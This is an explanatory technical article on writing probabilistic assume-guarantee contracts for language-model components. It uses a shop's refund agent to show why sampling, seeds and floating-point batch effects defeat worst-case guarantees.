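# Assume-guarantee contracts for stochastic AI components: why deterministic contracts fail and how to write probabilistic ones

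## What an assume-guarantee contract says and how it is checked

An assume-guarantee contract specifies one part of a larger system. Its assumption describes the inputs and surroundings the part needs, and its guarantee describes what the part will do when the assumption holds. Engineers use these contracts so that separate teams, often in separate companies, can build the parts of a car or an aircraft and fit them together without re-testing the whole. The idea comes from research on proving computer programs correct. In its classical form, a part fails its contract if it violates the guarantee in even one situation that the assumption permits.

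Engineers now also write contracts for components that contain a large language model, a program trained to produce text. These components choose their outputs partly at random, and their numerical results can vary with the hardware and the load on the server. Their developers also test them on only a sample of the inputs they will receive in use. Engineers therefore often cannot guarantee that such a component will meet a strict contract, and a useful contract usually has to state how often the component may fail and over which inputs.

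### From program proofs to supply chains

The basic idea goes back to a 1949 conference in Cambridge, where Alan Turing asked how one can check a routine "in the sense of making sure that it is right". He wanted programmers to attach definite assertions to a routine, which a checker could then verify one at a time (Apt and Olderog, *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, 2019). Robert Floyd turned this into a formal method for flowcharts in 1967, and Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) did the same for programs written as text. Hoare's notation, now written {P} S {Q} and called a Hoare triple, means that if the precondition P is true before program S starts, the postcondition Q is true when S finishes. The triple does not guarantee that S finishes, which needs a separate argument.

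Two of Hoare's rules reappear in the later theory of contracts. Under the rule of consequence, a triple stays true if one strengthens its precondition or weakens its postcondition. Under the rule of composition, if {P} S1 {R} and {R} S2 {Q} are true, then so is {P} S1; S2 {Q}, because S1 establishes the condition R that S2 needs. Hoare also saw that a maintainer can replace any subroutine with another that meets the same criterion, and the proof of the rest of the program still holds.

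Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explained preconditions and postconditions by comparing a call to a routine with hiring a courier in Paris. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no dimension above 2 metres, and pays 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing if the package exceeds these limits. Similarly, in software, if a call breaks the precondition, the bug is in the calling code, and if the routine breaks the postcondition after a proper call, the bug is in the routine. Contrary to common advice, Meyer argued that a routine should not re-check its own precondition, because redundant checks add code and therefore more places for errors.

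Preconditions and postconditions suit a program that starts, runs and stops. But a brake controller keeps exchanging signals with the rest of the car, so its contract has to cover whole histories of inputs and outputs. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) develops a theory for such cases, with car and aircraft makers in mind. These companies buy entire subsystems from suppliers and discover errors late, when they join the subsystems together. The resulting delays show up in a 2008 industry survey reprinted in *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018). In the automotive sector, 63 percent of integration, test and verification tasks ran late, against about 30 percent of architecture and specification tasks. The 2018 work traces a recurrent kind of failure between companies to missing information about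 the conditions of use, which an explicit assumption would supply.

### Components as sets of behaviours

In this theory a behaviour, or run, is one complete record of a component's inputs and outputs, and a component is the set of all behaviours it can show. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) gives the example of a voltage amplifier whose output always equals its input, which is the set of all pairs (x, y) with y = x. Assumptions and guarantees are also sets of behaviours. The assumption A contains every behaviour in which the component's surroundings behave as required, and the guarantee G contains every behaviour with an acceptable outcome. When engineers connect two components, the combined system can show only the behaviours found in both sets, so it is the intersection (∩) of the two.

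A component M satisfies the contract (A, G) when

M ∩ A ⊆ G,

that is, when every behaviour of M that meets the assumption also lies inside the guarantee. Benveniste and colleagues give two equivalent forms. One is M ∩ A ∩ ¬G = ∅, where ¬G is the set of all behaviours outside G and ∅ is the empty set. In this form the check is a search for a counterexample: a run of M that meets the assumption and breaks the guarantee. The other is M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, so that each run either keeps the guarantee or falls outside the assumption.

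The set G ∪ ¬A is the largest component that satisfies the contract, and replacing G with it gives the contract's saturated form. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021) uses the proof-checking program Coq to prove that saturating a contract does not change which components satisfy it. Saturation shortens the formulas for comparing and combining contracts.

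The saturated form also shows that a run outside A satisfies the contract whatever happens in it, so a component whose assumption never holds in practice satisfies its contract but is useless. Anyone who accepts a contract should therefore read the assumption as closely as the guarantee.

### The refund contract

Suppose an online shop uses an AI component to settle complaints. The component reads a customer's message and an order record and outputs a refund amount r, which a payment component then pays. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies the classical contract to AI agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools, and treats an agent's sequence of tool calls as its behaviour. In a similar example from that paper, an agent must issue refunds only within an authorised limit, on the assumption that a policy service supplies valid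 authorisation data.

In the shop's case the order record contains T, the total that the customer paid. The assumption is that the record is present and that T is correct and not negative. There are two guarantees:

- **R1:** the refund never exceeds the order total, r ≤ T.
- **R2:** the refund is the amount that the shop's refund policy grants.

Ordinary code can check R1 on any run by comparing two numbers. To check R2, someone has to read the message, work out what happened to the customer and apply the policy.

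Suppose a deterministic program replaces the AI component. If the message contains the word "damaged" and the order is at most 30 days old, the program sets r to the item's list price L. Otherwise it sets r to 0. The second branch satisfies R1 because 0 ≤ T for every permitted order. The first satisfies R1 only if L ≤ T, which the assumption does not imply. In one counterexample, a customer uses a discount voucher to pay 90 euros for an item with a list price of 100 euros, and the program refunds 100 euros. This run belongs to M and to A but not to G, so the program fails the contract, no matter how many other orders it handles properly.

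The programmer can fix this in two ways. She can strengthen the assumption by adding L ≤ T, which makes the program correct without changing it but requires the rest of the shop never to send it discounted orders. Or she can change the first branch to set r to the smaller of L and T. In Hoare's notation the claim is then {T ≥ 0} S {r ≤ T}, and it holds in both branches because the smaller of L and T is at most T, and 0 is at most T by the precondition. This argument does not depend on the text of the message, so it covers every message a customer could write without requiring any test runs.

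R2 is harder to check even for this small program, for reasons unrelated to chance. Formally, it is a set of runs like any other guarantee, so the formula M ∩ A ⊆ G applies, but the theory gives no way to tell which runs belong to the set. A customer who writes that the vase arrived in pieces gets nothing, because the message does not contain the word "damaged". If the policy covers breakage, almost any reader would call that a violation. But if the customer writes that the box was crushed and the vase has a hairline mark, two experienced clerks may disagree about what the policy grants, and therefore about whether the run is a counterexample.

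### Replacing and connecting components

One contract refines another when it has a weaker assumption and a stronger guarantee. For saturated contracts, (A′, G′) refines (A, G) when A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G. Suppose the shop's contract assumes messages in English and guarantees R1, and a supplier offers a component that accepts any language and never refunds more than T or 500 euros, whichever is smaller. Under this contract, the shop can install the new component without examining anything else, because it works wherever the old one had to work and keeps the old guarantee. This is Hoare's replaceable subroutine in set notation. A contract that guaranteed R2 would rule the component out, because the 500-euro cap would break R2 whenever the policy grants 800 euros.

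Composition deals with components that work side by side. Let the payment component's contract assume r ≤ T and guarantee that p, the amount it pays out, equals r. Its assumption is precisely the refund component's guarantee R1, so nobody outside the two components has to arrange for it. Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger (2014), in *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design*, put the general case as follows. The combined guarantee is G1 ∩ G2, and the combined assumption is the largest set A for which

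A ∩ G2 ⊆ A1 and A ∩ G1 ⊆ A2.

In words, the outside world together with one component's guarantee must deliver what the other component assumes. The first condition amounts to A ⊆ A1 ∪ ¬G2 and the second to A ⊆ A2 ∪ ¬G1, so the largest possible A is the intersection of those two right-hand sides. In a saturated contract every run outside the guarantee lies inside the assumption, and with that the intersection simplifies to the usual composition formula:

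G = G1 ∩ G2

A = (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2)

The last term admits runs in which one of the components has broken its guarantee. This is harmless, because components that keep their contracts never produce such runs. The term also removes r ≤ T from the assumptions about the outside world, so every run of the refund system with a correct order total now falls within A. In each of those runs, the combined guarantee gives r ≤ T and p = r. The shop therefore never pays out more than the customer paid (p ≤ T), a property that neither contract contains by itself.

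This is useful to separate teams because of a lemma that Benveniste and colleagues proved in 2007. If M1 satisfies the first contract and M2 the second, the two components together satisfy the composed contract. For saturated contracts, satisfaction means M1 ⊆ G1 and M2 ⊆ G2, so M1 ∩ M2 ⊆ G1 ∩ G2. A manufacturer can therefore split a system into contracts, confirm on paper that their composition refines the contract for the whole, and, as Incer Romeo describes, give each one to a different supplier. The suppliers need not see each other's work. Under Meyer's rule, the payment component would not even check that r ≤ T.

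### What the classical method relies on

The method depends on three features of the theory. First, satisfaction is binary. M satisfies the contract if M ∩ A lies inside G, and otherwise it does not.

One counterexample is therefore enough to show that a component does not implement a contract. Kastenbaum and colleagues describe a component by the states it allows, and count it as implementing a contract only if every one of those states satisfies the contract. Testing can find bugs but not guarantee their absence, as Benveniste and colleagues wrote in 2014. A thousand correct refunds, for example, do not establish R1 if some permitted order remains untried.

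Finally, guarantees chain by logical implication. If r ≤ T and p = r, then p ≤ T, and the conclusion is as certain after twenty components as after two. If r ≤ T held only in most runs, the payment component's assumption would also hold only in most runs, and the composition formula would give no information about the remaining runs.

This framework also covers components that behave randomly, because a component is a set of possible behaviours, and the set may contain several outputs for the same input. Suppose the corrected refund program tosses a coin and pays either the smaller of L and T or half that amount. Every damaged order then has two possible runs, both with r ≤ T, and the program satisfies R1 by much the same proof as before. Computer scientists have long reasoned about programs that leave such choices open, and the history by Apt and Olderog covers both nondeterministic and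 probabilistic programs.

The classical contract takes no account of how likely each outcome is. If the program paid the full list price only once in a million damaged orders, it would still fail R1, because that order could be a discounted one. In *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017) object that designs meant to hold over every uncertain behaviour tend to be overly conservative, and they put probabilities into the assumptions and guarantees. Language models are a problem for classical contracts because sampling can produce almost any amount, including amounts above T.

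## What sampling does to a worst-case guarantee

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits, and a model's vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, divide the process into steps, which for the shop's refund component look like this:

1. The model reads all the text so far (the shop's instructions, the order record, the customer's message and any tokens it has already written) and computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary.
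2. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.
3. In some systems, the decoder, which is the program that picks the tokens, sets the probability of the less likely ones to zero. This is truncation.
4. The decoder draws one token at random according to the probabilities.
5. It adds the token to the text and goes back to step 1, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

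The softmax formula for the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ is the temperature, a setting greater than zero. (Most authors write T for temperature, but here T is the order total.)

The voucher order has a total of 90 euros and a list price of 100 euros. Suppose the model is about to write the refund amount and, to keep the example small, that its vocabulary has only the four tokens 90, 45, 0 and 100. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, taken from a worked example by Hydari and Iqbal. These scores give the following probabilities.

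| Temperature | 90 | 45 | 0 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The decoder lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, generates a number in that range and picks the token whose interval contains it. At temperature 1, the last interval, from about 0.981 to 1, belongs to the token 100. If the number falls there, the refund exceeds the order total and violates R1.

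### Why every output is possible

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so softmax gives every token a positive probability, however low its score. The probability of a whole text y₁ … yₙ, given the input x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁),

multiplied by the probability that the model stops there. A product of positive numbers is positive. Without truncation, then, the model can output every string of tokens up to the length limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are already about 10⁹⁴ strings of length 20.

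Training a softmax model does not reduce the probability of any token sequence to zero. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case. The software that prepares training text splits each text into tokens in one fixed way, so other splits of the same text never occur in the training data, no matter how much of it there is. Models that use softmax still give each of those splits some probability.

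For the refund component, M ∩ A therefore contains every permitted order and message paired with every possible text. One of these pairs is the voucher order with a refund of 100 euros, so M ∩ A ⊆ G is false for R1. It is also false for R2 and for any other guarantee that excludes even one output on one permitted input.

The argument uses no facts about the particular model. A model carefully trained to settle complaints and a model with random weights have the same set of possible behaviours if they share a vocabulary and a length limit, so the classical theory treats them as the same component. The shop would prefer the trained model because it rarely overpays. A classical contract, however, cannot express that a violation is possible but rare.

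Rounding weakens the argument slightly. In 32-bit arithmetic at temperature 1, a token that scores more than about 100 below the top token gets a probability of exactly zero. To rely on this, an engineer would have to show that, for every message a customer could send, every way of writing an excessive amount includes such a token.

### Truncation, greedy decoding and seeds

This argument may not hold if the decoder truncates the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and scale up those of the kept tokens to sum to 1. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) contrasts the resulting distributions with the "dense" one that softmax produces, in which every word has some probability. With k = 3, the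 voucher order can no longer lead to a refund of 100 euros at this step, and R1 could in principle hold in every run.

However, truncation removes improbable tokens, and a violation can be probable. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) explains that a trained model gives a little probability to words that could not occur in real text, and that truncation should remove those words while keeping any word above a small threshold. "100" is ordinary text in a message about refunds. If the customer writes "I paid 100 euros for this vase", the scores of "100" and "45" might swap. "100" would then have a probability of 20.2 percent before truncation, and rescaling with k = 2 would raise it to 24.1 percent. The model can also spell an amount in several ways, for instance as the single token 100 or as 1 followed by 00. Vieira and colleagues count hundreds of token encodings for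 the string "Hello, world". Truncation protects R1 only if it blocks every spelling of every excessive amount.

Greedy decoding goes further and always takes the most probable token, which is what sampling approaches as the temperature falls towards zero. (Setting τ = 0 in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats "temperature zero" as an instruction to decode greedily.) The next section shows that the computation often varies between runs, but if it is exactly the same each time, each input has exactly one output. The voucher order then produces 90 on every run, and R1 could be true of the component.

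But the shop still has to check whether it is true for every message a customer might write. The shop can't go through a short list of branches, as it could with the small refund program, and tests cover only the messages that someone tries. If some message makes 100 the most probable token, greedy decoding produces the excessive refund every time that message arrives. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies this situation. The model in the paper decodes greedily, so the probability of a bad output comes entirely from the random choice of input.

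Greedy decoding can also lower a component's success rate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 software-repair tasks, ten times for each configuration. With one set of tools, an agent built on DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4 percent at temperature 0. Temperature made no significant difference for another model, Devstral-2.

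Greedy decoding makes test results easier to reproduce, but it would be a mistake for a shop to test with it and then sample in service, because the component it tested would differ from the one it runs. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic CHAOS* that single deterministic runs gave risk estimates that were too low, because rare bad outputs appeared only when they sampled repeatedly and varied the prompts. Their broader claim, that deterministic decoding is harmful in general, is more debatable, but the case against testing this way does not depend on it.

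If the shop rents its model, it may not be able to choose the sampling settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to leave out the temperature, top-k and top-p settings, and some values produce an error. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page says that support for settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

A third possible repair is to fix the seed, the starting value from which a pseudo-random number generator deterministically computes its sequence of numbers. The "random" numbers in the draw usually come from such a generator. Hydari and Iqbal prove by induction that two copies of a model with the same seed and input write the same text. At each step, both copies compute the same probabilities from the same text and get the same number from their generators. They therefore pick the same token, so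 their texts and generators still match at the next step. The proof assumes identical software, settings and numerical results.

The output is then a function of the input and the seed, and the contract has to hold for every seed the shop uses. Using a new seed for each call changes little. If the generator accepts 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion, an order on which one run in a million breaks R1 still has roughly 4,300 seeds that lead to a violation. If the shop uses seed 42 for every call, the output depends only on the input, as with greedy decoding, and the shop still has the problem of checking all the messages. Changing one word of a message also shifts the probabilities, so the same random number can select a different token, and good results on the tested messages do not guarantee good results on new ones.

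Providers promise less than the proof suggests. OpenAI describes its seed setting as "best effort" and expects matching requests to give "mostly" identical outputs. Microsoft warns that longer outputs are generally less deterministic even with a seed. One reason is that small numerical differences shift the probabilities before the draw. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that these shifts matter mainly for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

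### How small chances add up

A tiny chance per token becomes a larger one per reply. Suppose the model writes 500 tokens, including any reasoning before the amount, and at each step has a one-in-a-million chance of a token that ruins the reply, given that none has done so yet. The chance that the reply goes wrong is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0005,

or about one reply in 2,000.

The same calculation applies to calls. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query i its own probability qᵢ of producing an unwanted behaviour. If the model answers each of n queries once, the chance of at least one occurrence is

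1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ).

Suppose the refund component has improved to a 0.0001 chance of a violation per reply. Over 10,000 independent replies, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. To bring that below 1 percent, the shop would need to cut the chance per reply to about one in a million, which is about two in a billion per token for 500-token replies.

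The 63 percent figure assumes that violations are independent. If they share a cause, such as a badly worded instruction about vouchers, they may occur together during one sale and not at all in other months. The chance of at least one violation is then lower, but the shop has more to deal with when they do occur. The expected number is one per 10,000 calls in both cases.

Small tests easily miss violations this rare. A component with a 0.0001 chance of violation per case has about a 90 percent chance of showing no violations in 1,000 independent test cases. Jones and colleagues observe that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

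Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, measured how often one such event occurs. They gave a small story-writing model the same opening about a girl and an old cabinet more than a million times, and used a second model to score the stories for toxicity. About 1.24 stories in 100,000 crossed their threshold, or roughly 13 in the whole experiment. The model was tiny by current standards, so the figure is weak evidence about a commercial refund system. But an innocent, unchanging prompt still led to unwanted outputs, at a rate that a test of a few thousand runs would probably miss. Liu and colleagues also cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times daily.

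### Agents

An unlucky draw affects the rest of the reply it occurs in, and in an agent it can also change what the model reads next. Suppose the shop gives its component tools to look up the order, ask the customer for a photo or pass the case to staff before it decides on a refund. Hydari and Iqbal use a similar support agent to show how a few different tokens select a different tool. That tool returns a different result, which becomes part of the input to every later step.

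Repeated runs of the same task tend to diverge early. When Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs of DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1, the median position of the first difference was the fifth token. Only some of these differences matter. In one pair of runs by another model, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Both runs used temperature zero, so numerical differences, rather than sampling, must have separated them.

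Runs vary more on some tasks than on others. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers ten runs of each of 100 tasks on four models. By the second step, runs had diverged on 18.8 percent of tasks overall and on 50.5 percent for a Llama model, and tasks with longer runs showed more distinct sequences of actions. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), task ambiguity affected consistency more than the choice of model did. The refund agent would therefore probably vary most on messages like the one about the hairline mark on the vase, where experienced clerks also disagree.

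Average success rates do not show this variation between tasks. With a more elaborate set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of tasks on a single attempt. It solved 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent all five times. If every task had the same 34.4 percent chance, it would have solved only about 0.5 percent all five times. So the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The 52.9 percent figure is useful to a programmer who can run five attempts and keep one that works, but not to the shop, which cannot easily take back a refund the payment component has paid.

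An agent's own random choices help determine its later inputs, and this is the main difficulty for a contract. Suppose the shop tests the final step, where the agent sets the amount, on inputs saved from earlier runs. If the agent looked up the order first in all of those runs, the test contains no cases in which it asked for a photo and received one, so the measured violation rate is for the wrong mix of inputs. The shop should test complete runs, from the customer's first message to the amount that reaches the payment component, and the contract's probability should cover the whole run.

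### Listing the sources of randomness

The shop needs to write down which sources of randomness the violation probability covers before anyone quantifies it. For each source, the shop can fix the value, let it vary in tests as it does in service, or make it part of the assumption. The list below adapts a typology by Hydari and Iqbal to the refund component.

| Source | What varies | What the shop writes in the contract |
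|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | Which token the decoder draws | Temperature and truncation settings, or the provider's defaults; a new seed for each call |
| Numerical computation | Small changes in scores with hardware and server load | Tests run under normal load, on the service that customers will use |
| Model version | The provider's updates | A named version; the measured probability lapses when it changes |
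| Context | Which policy passages and earlier messages the model receives | Retrieval runs in tests as it does in service |
| Retries | How often the shop's code asks again after an unusable reply | The retry rule; one case includes all its attempts |
| Tools and records | Order data, the date, replies from other systems | T is correct (assumption); other results vary as in service |
| Customers | Which complaints arrive, and how customers word them | The input distribution |

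Retries make an excessive refund more likely per complaint than per reply, and a test that counts single replies would miss the difference. Suppose one reply in ten is not a number and one in 10,000 is an excessive amount. If the shop's code retries until it gets a number, each complaint has about a 1.1 in 10,000 chance of ending in an excessive refund, because every unusable reply leads to another draw. The difference is small here, but it grows with the share of unusable replies. If half were unusable, the chance per complaint would be 2 in 10,000.

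## Why the same input can give different outputs at temperature zero

In practice, greedy decoding often gives different replies to the same message, though in theory it should give the same reply every time. Horace He tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. He gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

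All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so the difference did no harm. But if the refund component paid 100 euros instead of 90 on the voucher order in 8 runs out of 1,000, it would break R1. A test that repeated the order 50 times would miss the problem about two times in three.

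### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4.

(1230 + 4) + 4: the first sum, 1234, rounds to 1230, and so does the second. The result is 1230.

1230 + (4 + 4): the bracket gives 8, and 1238 rounds to 1240.

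The exact answer is 1238. Neither computation contains a mistake, but floating-point addition is not associative, which means that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, although the exact total is zero.

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1.0, whose sum depends on the order of addition in BF16 but not in FP32.

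### From server load to a different token

A model computes each score from a very large number of additions. To use its hardware efficiently, a server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip with many cores. Small programs called kernels carry out the operations.

When a batch is large, a kernel can keep every core busy by giving each one whole sums to add. A small batch has too few sums for that, so the kernel splits each sum into parts, adds the parts on separate cores and then adds the subtotals. For instance, a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens might run as a single sum on a busy server and as four parts of 250 on a quiet one. The exact total is the same, but the different grouping changes the rounding.

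*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways the server's state affects how additions are grouped. A server may have kept its calculations for the start of a prompt from an earlier request. It may also read 100 tokens together and then write 50 one at a time, which groups the additions differently from reading all 150 at once.

These differences are tiny, and they change a greedy choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. In BF16, neighbouring numbers between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart. Suppose a customer with a voucher order writes that she paid 100 euros. On a quiet server, the token 90 scores 2.516 and the token 100 scores 2.500. During a sale, the different grouping moves each score by one step, to 2.500 and 2.516. The component now refunds 100 euros, so R1, which held on the quiet server, fails on the busy one even though the message, model and settings are the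 same.

Yuan and colleagues recorded one run in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64. Once two runs choose different words, the model predicts every later word from different text, so the rest of the reply can differ widely.

### Why thread timing is the wrong explanation

Many writers attribute the variation to the timing of threads, the streams of work that a GPU runs in parallel. They say that cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes one of their sentences and corrects it.

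Some GPU operations add results in order of arrival, but the ones a language model uses to produce text almost never do. Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got results identical to the last bit. A server that receives the same requests in the same batches therefore returns the same outputs. But each customer controls only one of those requests, and the load changes from minute to minute, so the batches change and the outputs can vary. This also happens on CPUs and on Google's TPUs.

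This correction is useful to anyone writing a contract, because engineers could do little about chance timing inside a chip, but they can stop the batch from affecting the result, a property called batch invariance. Thinking Machines Lab achieved it by rewriting the three kinds of operation that involve long sums so that each always adds in the same order. For attention, the operation that relates a token to earlier ones, they fixed the size of the parts instead of their number, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. With the rewritten operations, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical.

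### How much the results vary

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations was as follows, in percentage points:

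| Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (competition mathematics) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| LiveCodeBench-Easy (programming) | 1.67 | 1.28 | 0.37 |

The 9.15 points in the first row looks large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500 the score moved by only about a point, even though more than 90 percent of the replies diverged in wording under BF16, compared with 2.2 percent under FP32.

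FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of replies diverge. Higher precision makes near-ties much rarer but does not rule them out, so it cannot restore a pointwise guarantee.

Overall scores can also stay nearly the same when individual answers change. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school math problems to the model Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of server load, using the default settings of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent because about as many answers became right as became wrong. *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang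 and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in diffusion language models, which can fill in many tokens in parallel.

The shop could therefore measure about the same violation rate on a quiet server and a busy one, even though different messages trigger the violations on each. A contract that specifies a violation probability can still hold under these conditions, but a developer will find it much harder to reproduce one customer's excessive refund.

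Fu and colleagues looked at token probabilities instead of finished text, running four models on four kinds of accelerator chip, with 50 runs of each configuration. About 90 percent of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percent, and only about 1 percent moved by as much as 5 percent. The scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities did not, because under the softmax formula the effect of a score change depends on the probability. With two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 50 percent rises to 52.5, but one of 99 percent rises only to 99.1.

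Numerical variation is therefore unlikely to make a one-in-a-million overpayment common, but it matters when an excessive amount is already almost as probable as the right one. Fu and colleagues suggest estimating a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities of a single run. If the shop can see these probabilities, it can search its test logs for cases where the two most likely amounts have similar probabilities, and repeat those cases under different loads.

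Experiments disagree about which loads cause the most variation. Fu and colleagues found that variation grew with batch size, whereas Yuan and colleagues saw more of it with small batches. Fu's group used a single chip and Yuan's used two or four, which may explain the disagreement.

### Deterministic modes and their cost

SGLang and its main open-source rival, vLLM, now both offer a mode meant to remove this variation. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page lists support for many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, whereas an earlier vLLM page listed only NVIDIA's H100 generation or newer. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* page, its mode is off by default, so a team that has not turned it on should assume its results depend on load.

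These modes are slower because they give up the fastest kernel for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang's mode. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant operations reduce throughput by up to 74 percent. The slowdown can also affect other users. In an experiment from *LLM-42* (2026), a server produced 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests. Adding one request that needed determinism forced the whole batch through the slower kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second.

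The newest results suggest that most of this slowdown is avoidable. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the server chooses between kernels according to the batch. Their system, Detent, fixes the relevant choices before the server starts. In tests on two models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the default settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. But engineers have to tune it to the expected traffic, and one test took more than four times as long with the wrong tuning.

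Calling a mode deterministic also doesn't prove that it is deterministic for a particular model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define inference as deterministic if, on a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial random-number generator state get bit-identical scores at every position both reach. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two attention kernels. They varied the batch, split long prompts into pieces, compared processing a text as input with generating it, and reused stored calculations.

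On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four set-ups passed every comparison. The fourth, SGLang with the Triton attention kernel, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading and writing. On Gemma3-4B, all four set-ups failed some comparisons of every kind. Differing scores need not produce different tokens, and Qin and colleagues do not necessarily regard the mismatches as bugs. But the mismatches mean that a contract cannot rely on the temperature setting alone.

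Qin and colleagues also built a server program and used proof-checking software to show that it meets their definition. The program passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The proof assumes that some components, including the compiler and the GPU, work correctly. The program is also slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

### Proofs that fail for the deployed network

Rounding has caused a similar problem in formal verification, where researchers use programs called verifiers to try to prove pointwise guarantees about neural networks. A typical guarantee for an image classifier is that every image within a small distance of a given one gets the same label. Most verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network runs in floating point.

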